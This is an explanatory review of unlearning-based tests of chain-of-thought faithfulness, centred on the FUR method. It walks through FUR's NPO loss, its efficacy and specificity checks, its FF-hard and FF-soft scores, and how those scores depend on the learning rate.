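# How reliable is unlearning as a test of reasoning faithfulness?

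## What it takes to show that a model used its stated reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one piece of a word after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed while the model runs. Many models do better on hard questions when the prompt asks them to reason step by step before answering, and this written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT). A model can write sensible reasoning that played no part in its answer, though people tend to read the reasoning as an account of how the model got there. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. One test of faithfulness, introduced in 2025, uses unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some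 chosen knowledge. If the answer changes after the content of a reasoning step is removed, that step presumably contributed to the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was asked whether the rapper Eminem would perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The options were (A) yes and (B) no. The model wrote that Eminem is a skilled rapper but that this does not make him good at math. It added that his lyrics deal in storytelling and wordplay, and that clever rhymes about geometry differ from solving hard problems. This reasoning supports (B). A prompt can also ask for only the letter, without any reasoning, and the model's reply is then called the direct answer.

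The remark about rapping may well be the reason for (B). But the Olympiad is for school pupils and Eminem is in his fifties, so a model that has learned both facts could reach (B) from them. Or it could tend to answer "no" whenever a question pairs a celebrity with an unlikely talent. In either case, it might still write the same paragraph about rhymes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and much later work adopts this definition. They distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paragraph about Eminem is plausible, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. They argued that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could judge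 it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argued against yes-or-no verdicts. Every explanation leaves something out, so a thorough enough search will always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask how faithful the reasoning is for a particular model, task or input.

### Editing the written reasoning

The older tests edit the model's written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through questions from eight multiple-choice sets, then altered that reasoning before asking for the final answer. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn. On the Eminem question, the model would have to pick a letter after reading only that he is a skilled rapper. In another test they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model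 continue. Tutek and colleagues later ran a version of this test in which the altered sentence says Eminem is a talented mathematician who is not necessarily good at rapping. If the model still answers (B), it seems to have ignored the written reasoning.

How much the model's answers depended on its reasoning varied widely by subject. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the school-science sets ARC and OpenBookQA, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The model scored 96% on the easier ARC questions with or without reasoning, while on AQuA reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. Overall, though, accuracy gains did not reliably predict how much the answers depended on the reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning added about one point of accuracy, yet the answers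 were the second most sensitive to the edits. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a larger model can often predict the answer confidently before it writes anything.

No single test of whether a model used its stated reasoning can be treated as conclusive, because there is no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the results against. Reasoning that comes after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, just as a person can decide first and then report the reasons accurately. Tests that edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes are still in use. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

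The main objection is that deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the remark that Eminem is a rapper is deleted, the model still has that fact from training and can use it when it answers. The answer then stays (B) even if that fact produced it, and the test counts faithful reasoning as unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues raise this objection and add that inserting a mistake can make unfaithful reasoning look faithful. If the reasoning is changed to say that Eminem is a talented mathematician, the model may follow the text and switch to (A), even though it would otherwise have relied on something else. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) had already argued that such tests compare outputs with outputs and so measure self-consistency. When a model can answer without its reasoning,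 inserting a mistake cannot show whether it relied on the reasoning or on the question.

Recent evidence fits the objection. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced one word of the models' reasoning with its opposite in eight languages. On questions that mainly call for knowledge, the edit moved the probability of the model's answer for 4% of items in English and for 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to train on. On mostly mathematical questions, where recall helps less, overall reliance on the reasoning stayed roughly level across languages. They propose that a model relies on what it wrote when it cannot recall the answer, but do not claim to have established the mechanism. The four models were also small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and produced a usable chain and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions. Still, the pattern counts against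 reading the English figure as a measure of unfaithfulness, since the facts a model recalls may be the same facts it wrote down.

Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer also does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, had twelve models fill in intermediate structures, such as checklists, that determine the final decision by a fixed rule, and then edited those structures. On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts matched their own checklists about 72% of the time on average, but matched the checklist both before and after an edit only about 49% of the time. Without a checklist, the models were right about 82% of the time, which suggests they could get the verdict directly from the claim and the evidence.

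### Erasing the step from the weights

Tutek and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. Contextual faithfulness is whether the answer changes when someone alters the written reasoning but leaves the weights alone. Parametric faithfulness is whether the answer changes when someone erases the content of the stated reasoning from the weights. Others have adopted the terms, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction. To measure parametric faithfulness, Tutek and colleagues built FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), which unlearns one step at a time and then asks the model for a direct answer. The prompt contains no reasoning, so the model cannot copy its conclusion from there.

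The model wrote its stated reasoning before giving one answer, but the test looks at another answer, given without that reasoning. To deal with this mismatch, Tutek and colleagues keep only the questions on which the two answers agree, because they consider these the only cases where one can confidently take the reasoning behind both to be the same. That is still an assumption, and it is weak for questions with two options, because two quite different processes will often pick the same one.

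Unlearning needs a forget set, which is the text to be unlearned (here a single reasoning step), and a retain set, which is text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Without a retain set, unlearning a sentence about Eminem could damage the model's handling of sentences in general. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which follows FUR's procedure, draws the retain set from other reasoning steps in the same dataset.

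Researchers can examine what an erasure did in several ways. Relearning means training the unlearned model further to see whether the erased knowledge returns. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Concept removal deletes a property from those activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It is an older method related to the unlearning test, and much of what researchers know about the pitfalls of erasing information comes from it.

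### The inference and its conditions

Suppose someone unlearns the remark about rapping and the model's direct answer moves from (B) to (A). The natural conclusion is that the model had been using the remark. If the answer stays at (B), the natural conclusion is that it had not. Between them, these two conclusions rest on three conditions:

1. Unlearning made the step's content unavailable to the model.
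2. Unlearning changed nothing else that bears on the answer.
3. No other route to the same answer took over.

Tutek and colleagues take a changed answer as evidence that the model used its stated reasoning, provided that unlearning was successful and precise, which covers the first two conditions. The remaining condition appears in their discussion of unchanged answers, where they allow that FUR may have missed the true reasoning, the model may have had several valid lines of reasoning, or the explanation may have been unfaithful.

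| Did the model use the step? | Did the answer change? | Result | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct: the step counts as used | None needed to fail |
| Yes | No | False negative | The content stayed available, or another route gave the same answer |
| No | Yes | False positive | Unlearning changed something else that bears on the answer |
| No | No | Correct: the step counts as unused | None needed to fail |

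On the Eminem question, a false negative could occur because the unlearned model is less likely to write the sentence about rapping but still uses that fact to pick a letter. It could also occur because the model has actually lost the fact and now infers (B) from the age of Olympiad contestants. A harder case is a model that used both facts from the start. It would still answer (B) after losing either one, so a test that erases them one at a time would count neither as used.

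Unlearning can produce a false positive by damaging something other than the targeted step. Training against a sentence about Eminem and math might disturb what the model associates with the Olympiad, or its general ability to handle multiple-choice questions. Its answer could then change from (B) to (A) for reasons unrelated to the step. Changes beyond the intended loss are usually called collateral damage.

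Incomplete erasure is a bigger problem when the answer stays the same than when it changes. Weakening a fact may be enough to change an answer that depended on it, but if the answer doesn't change, the model may still be relying on what remains of the fact. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score, the rate at which they detect faithful reasoning, as a lower bound on faithfulness. But collateral damage from unlearning can also change answers, and with enough of these false positives the score would no longer be a lower bound.

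Meeting the first two conditions together is difficult. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured two closely related requirements for interventions on activations: completeness, how thoroughly an intervention transforms the property it targets, and selectivity, how little it disturbs other properties. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, so they scored each method by the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are high. Every method they tried traded one against the other, and none satisfied both. They worked with BERT, a small older language model, and a simple grammatical task, so their figures do not carry over to the weights of a modern chat model, though the tradeoff probably does. Tutek and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in unlearning, where unlearning a step more strongly puts the model's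 other abilities at risk.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Llama-3-8B wrote that Eminem is a rapper, so it has that information, but the information may not have helped to produce (B). Information is present in a model if some method can recover it from the weights or activations. The model uses it for a particular answer if the information helps to produce that answer.

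Experiments show that information can be present in a model's activations without clearly affecting its prediction at the point tested. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT's activations, then removed the information the probes had found to see whether BERT got worse at predicting words. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions from the activations cut it only to 90%. At that point in the network, only the parts of speech made a clear difference to the prediction. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may have used the phrase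 boundaries at an earlier stage, so a finding of "not used" applies only to the place where they intervened.

A similar gap appears in models small enough to check against a known solution. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read each position's nesting depth from the activations, yet deleting that signal did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's access to the one matching bracket reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, further interventions indicated that the nesting signal does feed into the step that finds the matching bracket, so calling it "unused" could be misleading.

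*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, after splitting the model's activations into many small components. Deleting components that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own true-or-false output flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting the same number of components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. This is one model on one task, but it shows that a probe can rely on information that contributes little to the model's answer. A model can even fail to use information about the correct answer. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly.

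A check on unlearning can show that a fact is still present in some form without showing that the model used it. Suppose that after the erasure a probe can still read "rapper" from the activations for the Eminem question, or that a little relearning brings the fact back. Either result casts doubt on an unchanged (B), because the model may have gone on using the fact. But the remaining trace may play no part in the answer, and in that case the erasure was good enough for the test. Canby and colleagues make a related point about concept removal. Earlier critics had asked whether further training could enable a model to use a removed property again. Canby and colleagues argue that, for interpreting an existing model, what matters is whether it already uses the property without that training.

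## How a reasoning step is unlearned and scored

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) test each sentence of the reasoning in two stages. They first unlearn that step and check that little else about the model has changed, then compare the model's direct answers from before and after unlearning. They start from the original model for each sentence.

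### From the question to the forget set

The model first answers each question twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once directly. For the direct answer, Tutek and colleagues read off the probability the model gives each option's letter, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and take the most probable letter. When writing its reasoning, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so each question has exactly one chain of thought.

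A question stays in the test only if the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. This excludes every question where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which are the questions where the reasoning most clearly mattered. The loss is probably small where reasoning barely helps. Llama-3-8B got 82% of the questions in ARC-Challenge (the harder part of the ARC science set) right without reasoning and 84% with it. But Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, went from 61% to 79% on a set of questions about sport, so the test must have dropped at least 18% of those questions.

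After unlearning, Tutek and colleagues again look only at the model's direct answer. If the altered model reasoned first, its reasoning would probably change too, and it would be unclear whether the answer changed because of the missing knowledge or because of the new reasoning.

Software splits the reasoning into sentences. A sentence counts as a step if it has at least two content words, which are nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. This rule discards fragments such as the "1." at the start of a numbered list. In the reasoning about Eminem, the first step is that he is a skilled rapper but not necessarily good at math, and its content words include "Eminem", "skilled", "rapper", "good" and "math".

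The forget set pairs each content word in a step with the text before it. For the Eminem step, one pair has text ending in "Eminem is a skilled" as its input and "rapper" as the output to forget. The set leaves out small connecting words because Tutek and colleagues found in early trials that unlearning every word of a step made the models less fluent. They wanted a model to lose the knowledge in the step but keep its ability to put reasoning into words. As a result, the training never targets the "not" in the Eminem step. It weakens the link between certain words and the text before them, which is close to erasing the claim but not quite the same.

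The retain set consists of one reasoning step from each of four other questions, picked at random from the same dataset. The model should keep predicting the content words of those four sentences as it did before unlearning, again given the text leading up to them.

### The loss and the weights it changes

The obvious way to make a model forget a text is to run its training backwards. A language model learns by raising the probability of the next word in its training data, and gradient ascent lowers that probability instead. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to the word $y$ after the text $x$. Gradient ascent then minimises

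$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit. As the probability of "rapper" approaches zero, its logarithm keeps falling, so the training never reaches a point where it has done enough. If it goes on for too long, the model stops working altogether.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement for this loss, described there as a "drop-in fix", and FUR uses it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from a method for training models on human preferences, Direct Preference Optimization, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. NPO keeps the worse response and drops the better one. The text to forget plays the part of the worse response:

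$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, which stays frozen, and $\beta$ is a positive number chosen in advance. The ratio $r$ is the word's current probability divided by its original probability. It starts at 1, and minimizing the loss reduces it, making "rapper" less likely to follow "Eminem is a skilled". The loss can't fall below zero, and it doesn't specify which word should replace "rapper".

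Its steadying effect shows up in the size of each update. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. As the word becomes less likely, $w$ shrinks and the push weakens. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) credits this adaptive weighting with preventing the breakdown that gradient ascent causes when run too long. In FUR, however, $\beta$ is 0.1, so the weight falls slowly. A word whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value still gets a push 77% as strong as at the start, and at a millionth the push is still 40% as strong. Since FUR makes only five updates per step, NPO must behave much like gradient ascent, and a good part of the protection must come from the short run and small updates.

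The rest comes from the retain set. For each content word in the four retained sentences, the original model has a full list of probabilities for what might come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list has moved from another, and is zero when they are identical. FUR adds its average over the retain set as a penalty:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right], \qquad L = L_{\text{NPO}} + K$$

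This term pushes the model to continue the four unrelated sentences as it would have before unlearning. The two terms have equal weight. The penalty covers only those four sentences, which are the kind of text found in reasoning steps. None of them prompts for a direct answer, so nothing in the training protects how the model chooses an answer letter. Tutek and colleagues check afterwards whether unlearning has damaged that ability.

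FUR also limits which weights can change. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes every position in the text separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Earlier research found that the MLP works somewhat like a memory for facts, and methods for editing single facts often alter its second matrix. FUR updates only the second matrix in each layer.

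Tutek and colleagues tried two of those editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, but decided against them because they need facts in a fixed format and handle paraphrases poorly, whereas reasoning steps are free text. NPO with another kind of retain term did slightly worse than NPO with the KL penalty.

Each iteration is one pass over the forget set, and because the forget set comes from a single sentence, each pass is one update. Unlearning a step takes five iterations. A chain with eight steps produces eight separately trained models, each of which has fully or partly unlearned one sentence.

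### Checking the erasure

Tutek and colleagues check every altered model for efficacy, which is how far unlearning lowered the probability of the erased step. For a step $r$ made up of $T$ tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), they define

$$p(r) = \frac{1}{T}\prod_{j=1}^{T} p(r_j \mid \text{prefix}, r_{<j}), \qquad E = \frac{p_{\text{before}}(r) - p_{\text{after}}(r)}{p_{\text{before}}(r)}$$

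The prefix consists of the question, the options and the earlier reasoning steps as the original model wrote them. The product is the probability of the whole sentence. The factor $1/T$ cancels in the formula for $E$, so an efficacy of 40% means the altered model gives the sentence 60% of its former probability. Unlearning is not meant to reach 100% efficacy, because a model that could never produce the sentence would probably have lost some fluency too.

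Specificity is the share of answers to other questions that stay the same. From each dataset they set aside 20 questions at random, and every altered model answers all 20:

$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}(y_k = y_k^{*})$$

Here $y_k$ is the original model's answer to question $k$, $y_k^{*}$ is the altered model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each changed answer lowers specificity by five percentage points. The learning rate sets the size of each update. For each model and dataset, the researchers chose the rate that gave the highest efficacy while keeping average specificity at about 95%.

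The last check tests general ability with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers school, university and professional subjects. Running it on every altered model would have taken too much compute, so the researchers ran it only after unlearning the steps of ten randomly chosen chains, about 50 steps in all.

The checks gave good results, with average specificity between 94.8% and 99.5% and no model's MMLU score moving by more than 0.3 percentage points. Efficacy varied far more. It reached 72% for Mistral-7B on the science set OpenBookQA but was 11% for Phi-3-mini on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The design set no single efficacy requirement for all models, so "unlearned" covers quite different amounts of erasure.

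### FF-hard and FF-soft

The main score, FF-hard, is built from a yes-or-no verdict on each question. If $y$ is the original direct answer and $y^{(i)*}$ is the direct answer after unlearning step $i$, then

$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \mathbf{1}\left(\text{there is a step } i \text{ such that } y \neq y^{(i)*}\right)$$

FF-hard for a dataset is the share of its questions on which this equals 1. If unlearning even one sentence of an eight-sentence chain changes the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful. Tutek and colleagues argue that one such step shows that the written reasoning captured the gist of what the model did.

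Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with mostly the same code. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, they report that a change in the answer after any of the five iterations counts. Llama-3.2-3B wrote about eight and a half steps per question on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each draw on several facts (the Eminem question is one of them). With five iterations per step, its answer had roughly 42 chances to change on each question, and a single change was enough to count.

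FF-soft is a score for a single step. It measures how much probability the original answer lost:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid \text{original model}) - p(y \mid \text{model without step } i)$$

If unlearning one step lowered the probability of (B) on the Eminem question from 0.9 to 0.3, FF-soft for that step would be 0.6. The score can also be negative. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning a background sentence raised the probability of the model's original answer, while unlearning any of the other three sentences lowered it.

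The scores can disagree because FF-hard measures only whether the model's top answer changes. If the model gave its answer a probability of 0.51, a slight disturbance can change the answer, and the chain then counts as faithful. A drop from 0.99 to 0.55 is far larger, but FF-hard stays at zero because the top answer is the same. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* introduces an intermediate score, the proportion of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. This score distinguishes a chain with one influential step from a chain in which every step matters, but it also misses probability shifts too small to change the answer.

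### How often the answer changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. They took 250 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, except for Sports, where the model judges statements about sport and they took 248. They set aside 20 questions from each dataset for the specificity check, which left about 230.

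For comparison, they also ran the older test that inserts a mistake into the written reasoning, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the mistakes. Each table cell gives FF-hard, followed by the percentage of questions on which an inserted mistake changed the answer. Both numbers cover only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers had agreed.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
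|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning at least one step changed the answer on 39.6% of the questions, while inserting a mistake changed it on 16.2%. Unlearning gave the higher figure in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on the written text may underestimate faithfulness.

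But the gap may have other causes. Their version of the mistake test leaves the rest of the chain unchanged, so if the final sentence is "the answer is therefore (B)", the model may still choose (B) despite a mistake in an earlier sentence. A higher number is also not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the true share of faithful chains in these datasets.

Differences between models also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.2-3B has the highest FF-hard on every dataset, yet without reasoning it answers only 50% of the Sports questions correctly, which is no better than chance. If it is guessing, its answers may well be easy to change, and its score of 64.9% would then partly reflect weak commitment as well as faithful reasoning. The three lowest scores in the table (22.2, 29.1 and 29.3) come from the three combinations of model and dataset with the lowest efficacy. Sports questions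 also share a lot of knowledge, so unlearning a fact for one question can properly change the answer to another. That change still lowers the specificity score, which limits how strongly the step can be unlearned.

The basic result replicates. While preparing control tasks to look for collateral damage, Mitsuhashi and colleagues obtained an average FF-hard of 36.3% for Llama-3-8B on four of the five datasets, compared with an original average of 36.0% on the same four.

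Single steps change the answer much less often than whole chains do. On the four datasets for which Tutek and colleagues give step-level figures, the rate ranges from 8.2% of steps (Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA) to 32.1% (Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA). For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning a step changed the answer to that step's own question 19.8% of the time, and the answer to an unrelated question from the same dataset 1.7% of the time. The step-level rate is a better comparison for specificity than FF-hard is, since both describe the effect of unlearning one sentence. The effect is clearly concentrated on the question that the step came from. It is harder to tell whether the step's content causes it, because the forget set also contains the question's vocabulary, which the unrelated questions mostly don't share.

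If the chains are of roughly similar length, the step-level rate implies that on the ARC-Challenge questions where Llama-3-8B changed its answer at all, unlearning a single step changed it about half the time. Sentences in one chain often repeat the same names and facts, so unlearning one may well weaken its neighbours. Or some answers may flip under almost any disturbance.

### The reasoning after unlearning

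Unlearning might change which letter a model picks without changing the reasoning it writes, so Tutek and colleagues had the altered models reason through the questions again. In one OpenBookQA example, a single iteration of unlearning moved all of the probability from Llama-3-8B's original answer to two of the alternatives, and the new chain of thought contained reasoning against the original answer.

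To see how common this was, they took cases in which unlearning had changed the model's direct answer and the unlearned model also gave that new answer after reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the old and new chains supported the same option. It judged that the chains supported different options in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was 81.5% on ARC-Challenge and 66.7% on StrategyQA.

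Tutek and colleagues see this as a sign that unlearning affected the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and even as confirmation that the model had used the unlearned steps. The selection of cases weakens the second claim. The sample included only cases where the model gave a new answer after new reasoning, so it would have been odd if that reasoning had usually supported the old answer. The percentages also exclude the cases that would point to a shallow effect, where the direct answer changed but the answer after reasoning did not. The percentages do show that the altered models could still write a coherent argument for an answer, which is evidence that unlearning had not simply broken them.

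### What people thought of the influential steps

Tutek and colleagues also examined whether people consider the steps with high FF-soft scores important. Fifteen graduate student volunteers familiar with language processing rated 100 steps from the two Llama models on ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA. For each step, the volunteer saw the model's answer and its full reasoning with one sentence highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how well that sentence supported the answer. For example, one question was whether George Washington's own speeches could have been recorded live to a compact disc, and the highlighted sentence might give his dates or the decade in which compact discs appeared.

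The correlation between these ratings and FF-soft was 0.15. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.34, so the true correlation could be zero. Only one person rated each step, so we can't tell how much two volunteers would have agreed. The sample also left out the many steps whose unlearning changed the answer's probability by less than 0.25, and 60 of the 100 steps came from the group with the largest drops.

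The paper takes the weak correlation as further evidence that faithfulness differs from plausibility. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's position that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. On that view, the weak correlation does not count against FUR, but it does not support FUR either, because FF-soft would also correlate weakly with human ratings if it mostly reflected accidental effects of unlearning.

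### The lower bound and the limits of unlearning

Tutek and colleagues say a step can confidently be called faithful if unlearning it changes the answer and leaves the model's general abilities intact. They consider an unchanged answer much less conclusive, because FUR may have missed the knowledge the model used, another valid line of reasoning may have led to the same answer, or the written reasoning may have been unfaithful. On ARC-Challenge, 60.4% of Llama-3-8B's chains fall into this undecided group, and FF-hard cannot show which of the three explanations applies to each chain.

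For this reason they call FF-hard a lower bound on the model's true faithfulness. Let $F$ be the share of questions on which the reasoning really was faithful, $m$ the share on which it was faithful but FUR missed it, and $f$ the share on which it was not faithful but the answer changed anyway. Then

$$\text{FF-hard} = F - m + f$$

The score is a lower bound as long as $f$ is no larger than $m$. Tutek and colleagues more or less assume that $f$ is zero, in which case the bound holds for any $m$. They base this assumption on the specificity and MMLU results, which make widespread damage unlikely but don't measure $f$ directly, because neither comes from testing the model on the question whose reasoning was unlearned.

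They acknowledge that unlearning methods "are imperfect" and that, for some steps, the method may miss where the information is stored in the weights or erase it badly. They expect better methods, such as CRISP and PISCES, to fit into the same framework. They say imperfect unlearning mainly lowers recall, meaning that the test will miss faithful reasoning, and they describe the test's precision as high. High precision follows if the failures consist of erasing too little. Erasing too much, or erasing the wrong thing, would raise $f$ and lower the precision.

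The evidence also comes only from multiple-choice questions in English. Tutek and colleagues chose tasks that depend on facts because facts are easier to unlearn than procedures such as arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence about mathematical reasoning. The test requires access to a model's weights, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only through an online interface.

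FUR is hard to apply to long reasoning because it trains a new model for each sentence, and models trained to reason at length can write thousands of tokens. With the full set of checks, one model on one dataset took about 17 hours and 40 minutes on average; the unlearning alone took just under two and a half hours. Tutek and colleagues suggest ranking the steps first and unlearning only the most promising ones. They also tried LoRA, which uses less compute and adjusts only a small number of added weights, on 30 questions each from Sports and StrategyQA. Its FF-hard scores matched or exceeded those from full training. With Llama-3.2-3B, every variant changed the answers to the same questions. They suggest that the targeted knowledge may occupy a small, simple part of that model's weights, though the same pattern would appear if those answers were simply the easiest to change.

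## How the strength of unlearning changes the score

The FF-hard of 30.7% for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA depends on the learning rate, which the experimenters chose and which works like a dose. Before the main experiment, Tutek and colleagues tried several rates on 30 questions for each model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA they got these results, in percent:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | FF-hard |
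|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 4.6 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 16.0 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 39.4 | 94.8 | 33.3 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 69.5 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.0 | 67.4 | 90.0 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 80.6 | 59.5 | 96.7 |

Raising the rate increased the score from 2 of 30 questions to 29 of 30. The original model and the reasoning it wrote didn't change, so neither did the true share of faithful chains.

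The highest scores are easy to discount because, at the highest learning rate, the altered models kept only 59.5% of their original answers to unrelated questions. That is not far above the 50% or so expected from random answers, since StrategyQA questions have two options. The scores at the middle rates are harder to interpret. The score rises from 33.3% at $1\times10^{-5}$ to 86.7% at $3\times10^{-5}$, and the published figure comes from the low end of that range.

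Answers can also change when unlearning is very weak. With Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ produced an efficacy of only 6.5%, but 30% of the answers changed. On TruthfulQA, the same rate gave an efficacy of 4.3% and changed 46.7% of the answers, while specificity stayed at 99.5%. Either slightly weakening the right fact was enough, or these answers were already unstable. Efficacy is also an average over steps, so a few steps may have lost much more than 6.5%.

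### Choosing the rate

Tutek and colleagues chose the most effective rate whose average specificity was at least 95% after rounding. They did not look at FF-hard when choosing, so they could not have picked a rate because it gave a high score.

The cutoff still has a large effect because the tested rates are far apart. On StrategyQA, the rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ qualified for Llama-3-8B only because its specificity of 94.8% rounds up to 95%. Without rounding, the rule would have selected $5\times10^{-6}$, lowering the score on the 30 questions from 33.3% to 10.0%. On Sports, $1\times10^{-5}$ failed with a specificity of 94.0%, so the rule selected half that rate, which lowered the score from 43.3% to 26.7%. For Mistral-7B on Sports, none of the rates in the published table met the rule on the 30 questions, though specificity reached 94.8% in the full experiment.

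The specificity figure is also more lenient than it looks. Tutek and colleagues average it over the five iterations, but they count a change of answer after any single iteration towards FF-hard. Damage usually grows as training continues. An average of 94.8% could come from values of 99%, 97%, 95%, 92% and 91%, in which case the last version of the model has changed 9% of unrelated answers, compared with the average of 5.2%.

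Using one learning rate for every model would not equalise the strength of unlearning. To reach an efficacy of between 31% and 44% on ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B needed a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and Phi-3-mini needed $1\times10^{-4}$, about 33 times as much. With LoRA, the best rates were roughly 100 times those for full training. It is therefore sensible to tune the rate to each model, but holding specificity near 95% equalises only the side effects that specificity can detect. Efficacy at the chosen rates on ARC-Challenge still ranged from 30.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 71.5% for Mistral-7B, so their FF-hard scores of 64.4% and 40.0% are not directly comparable.

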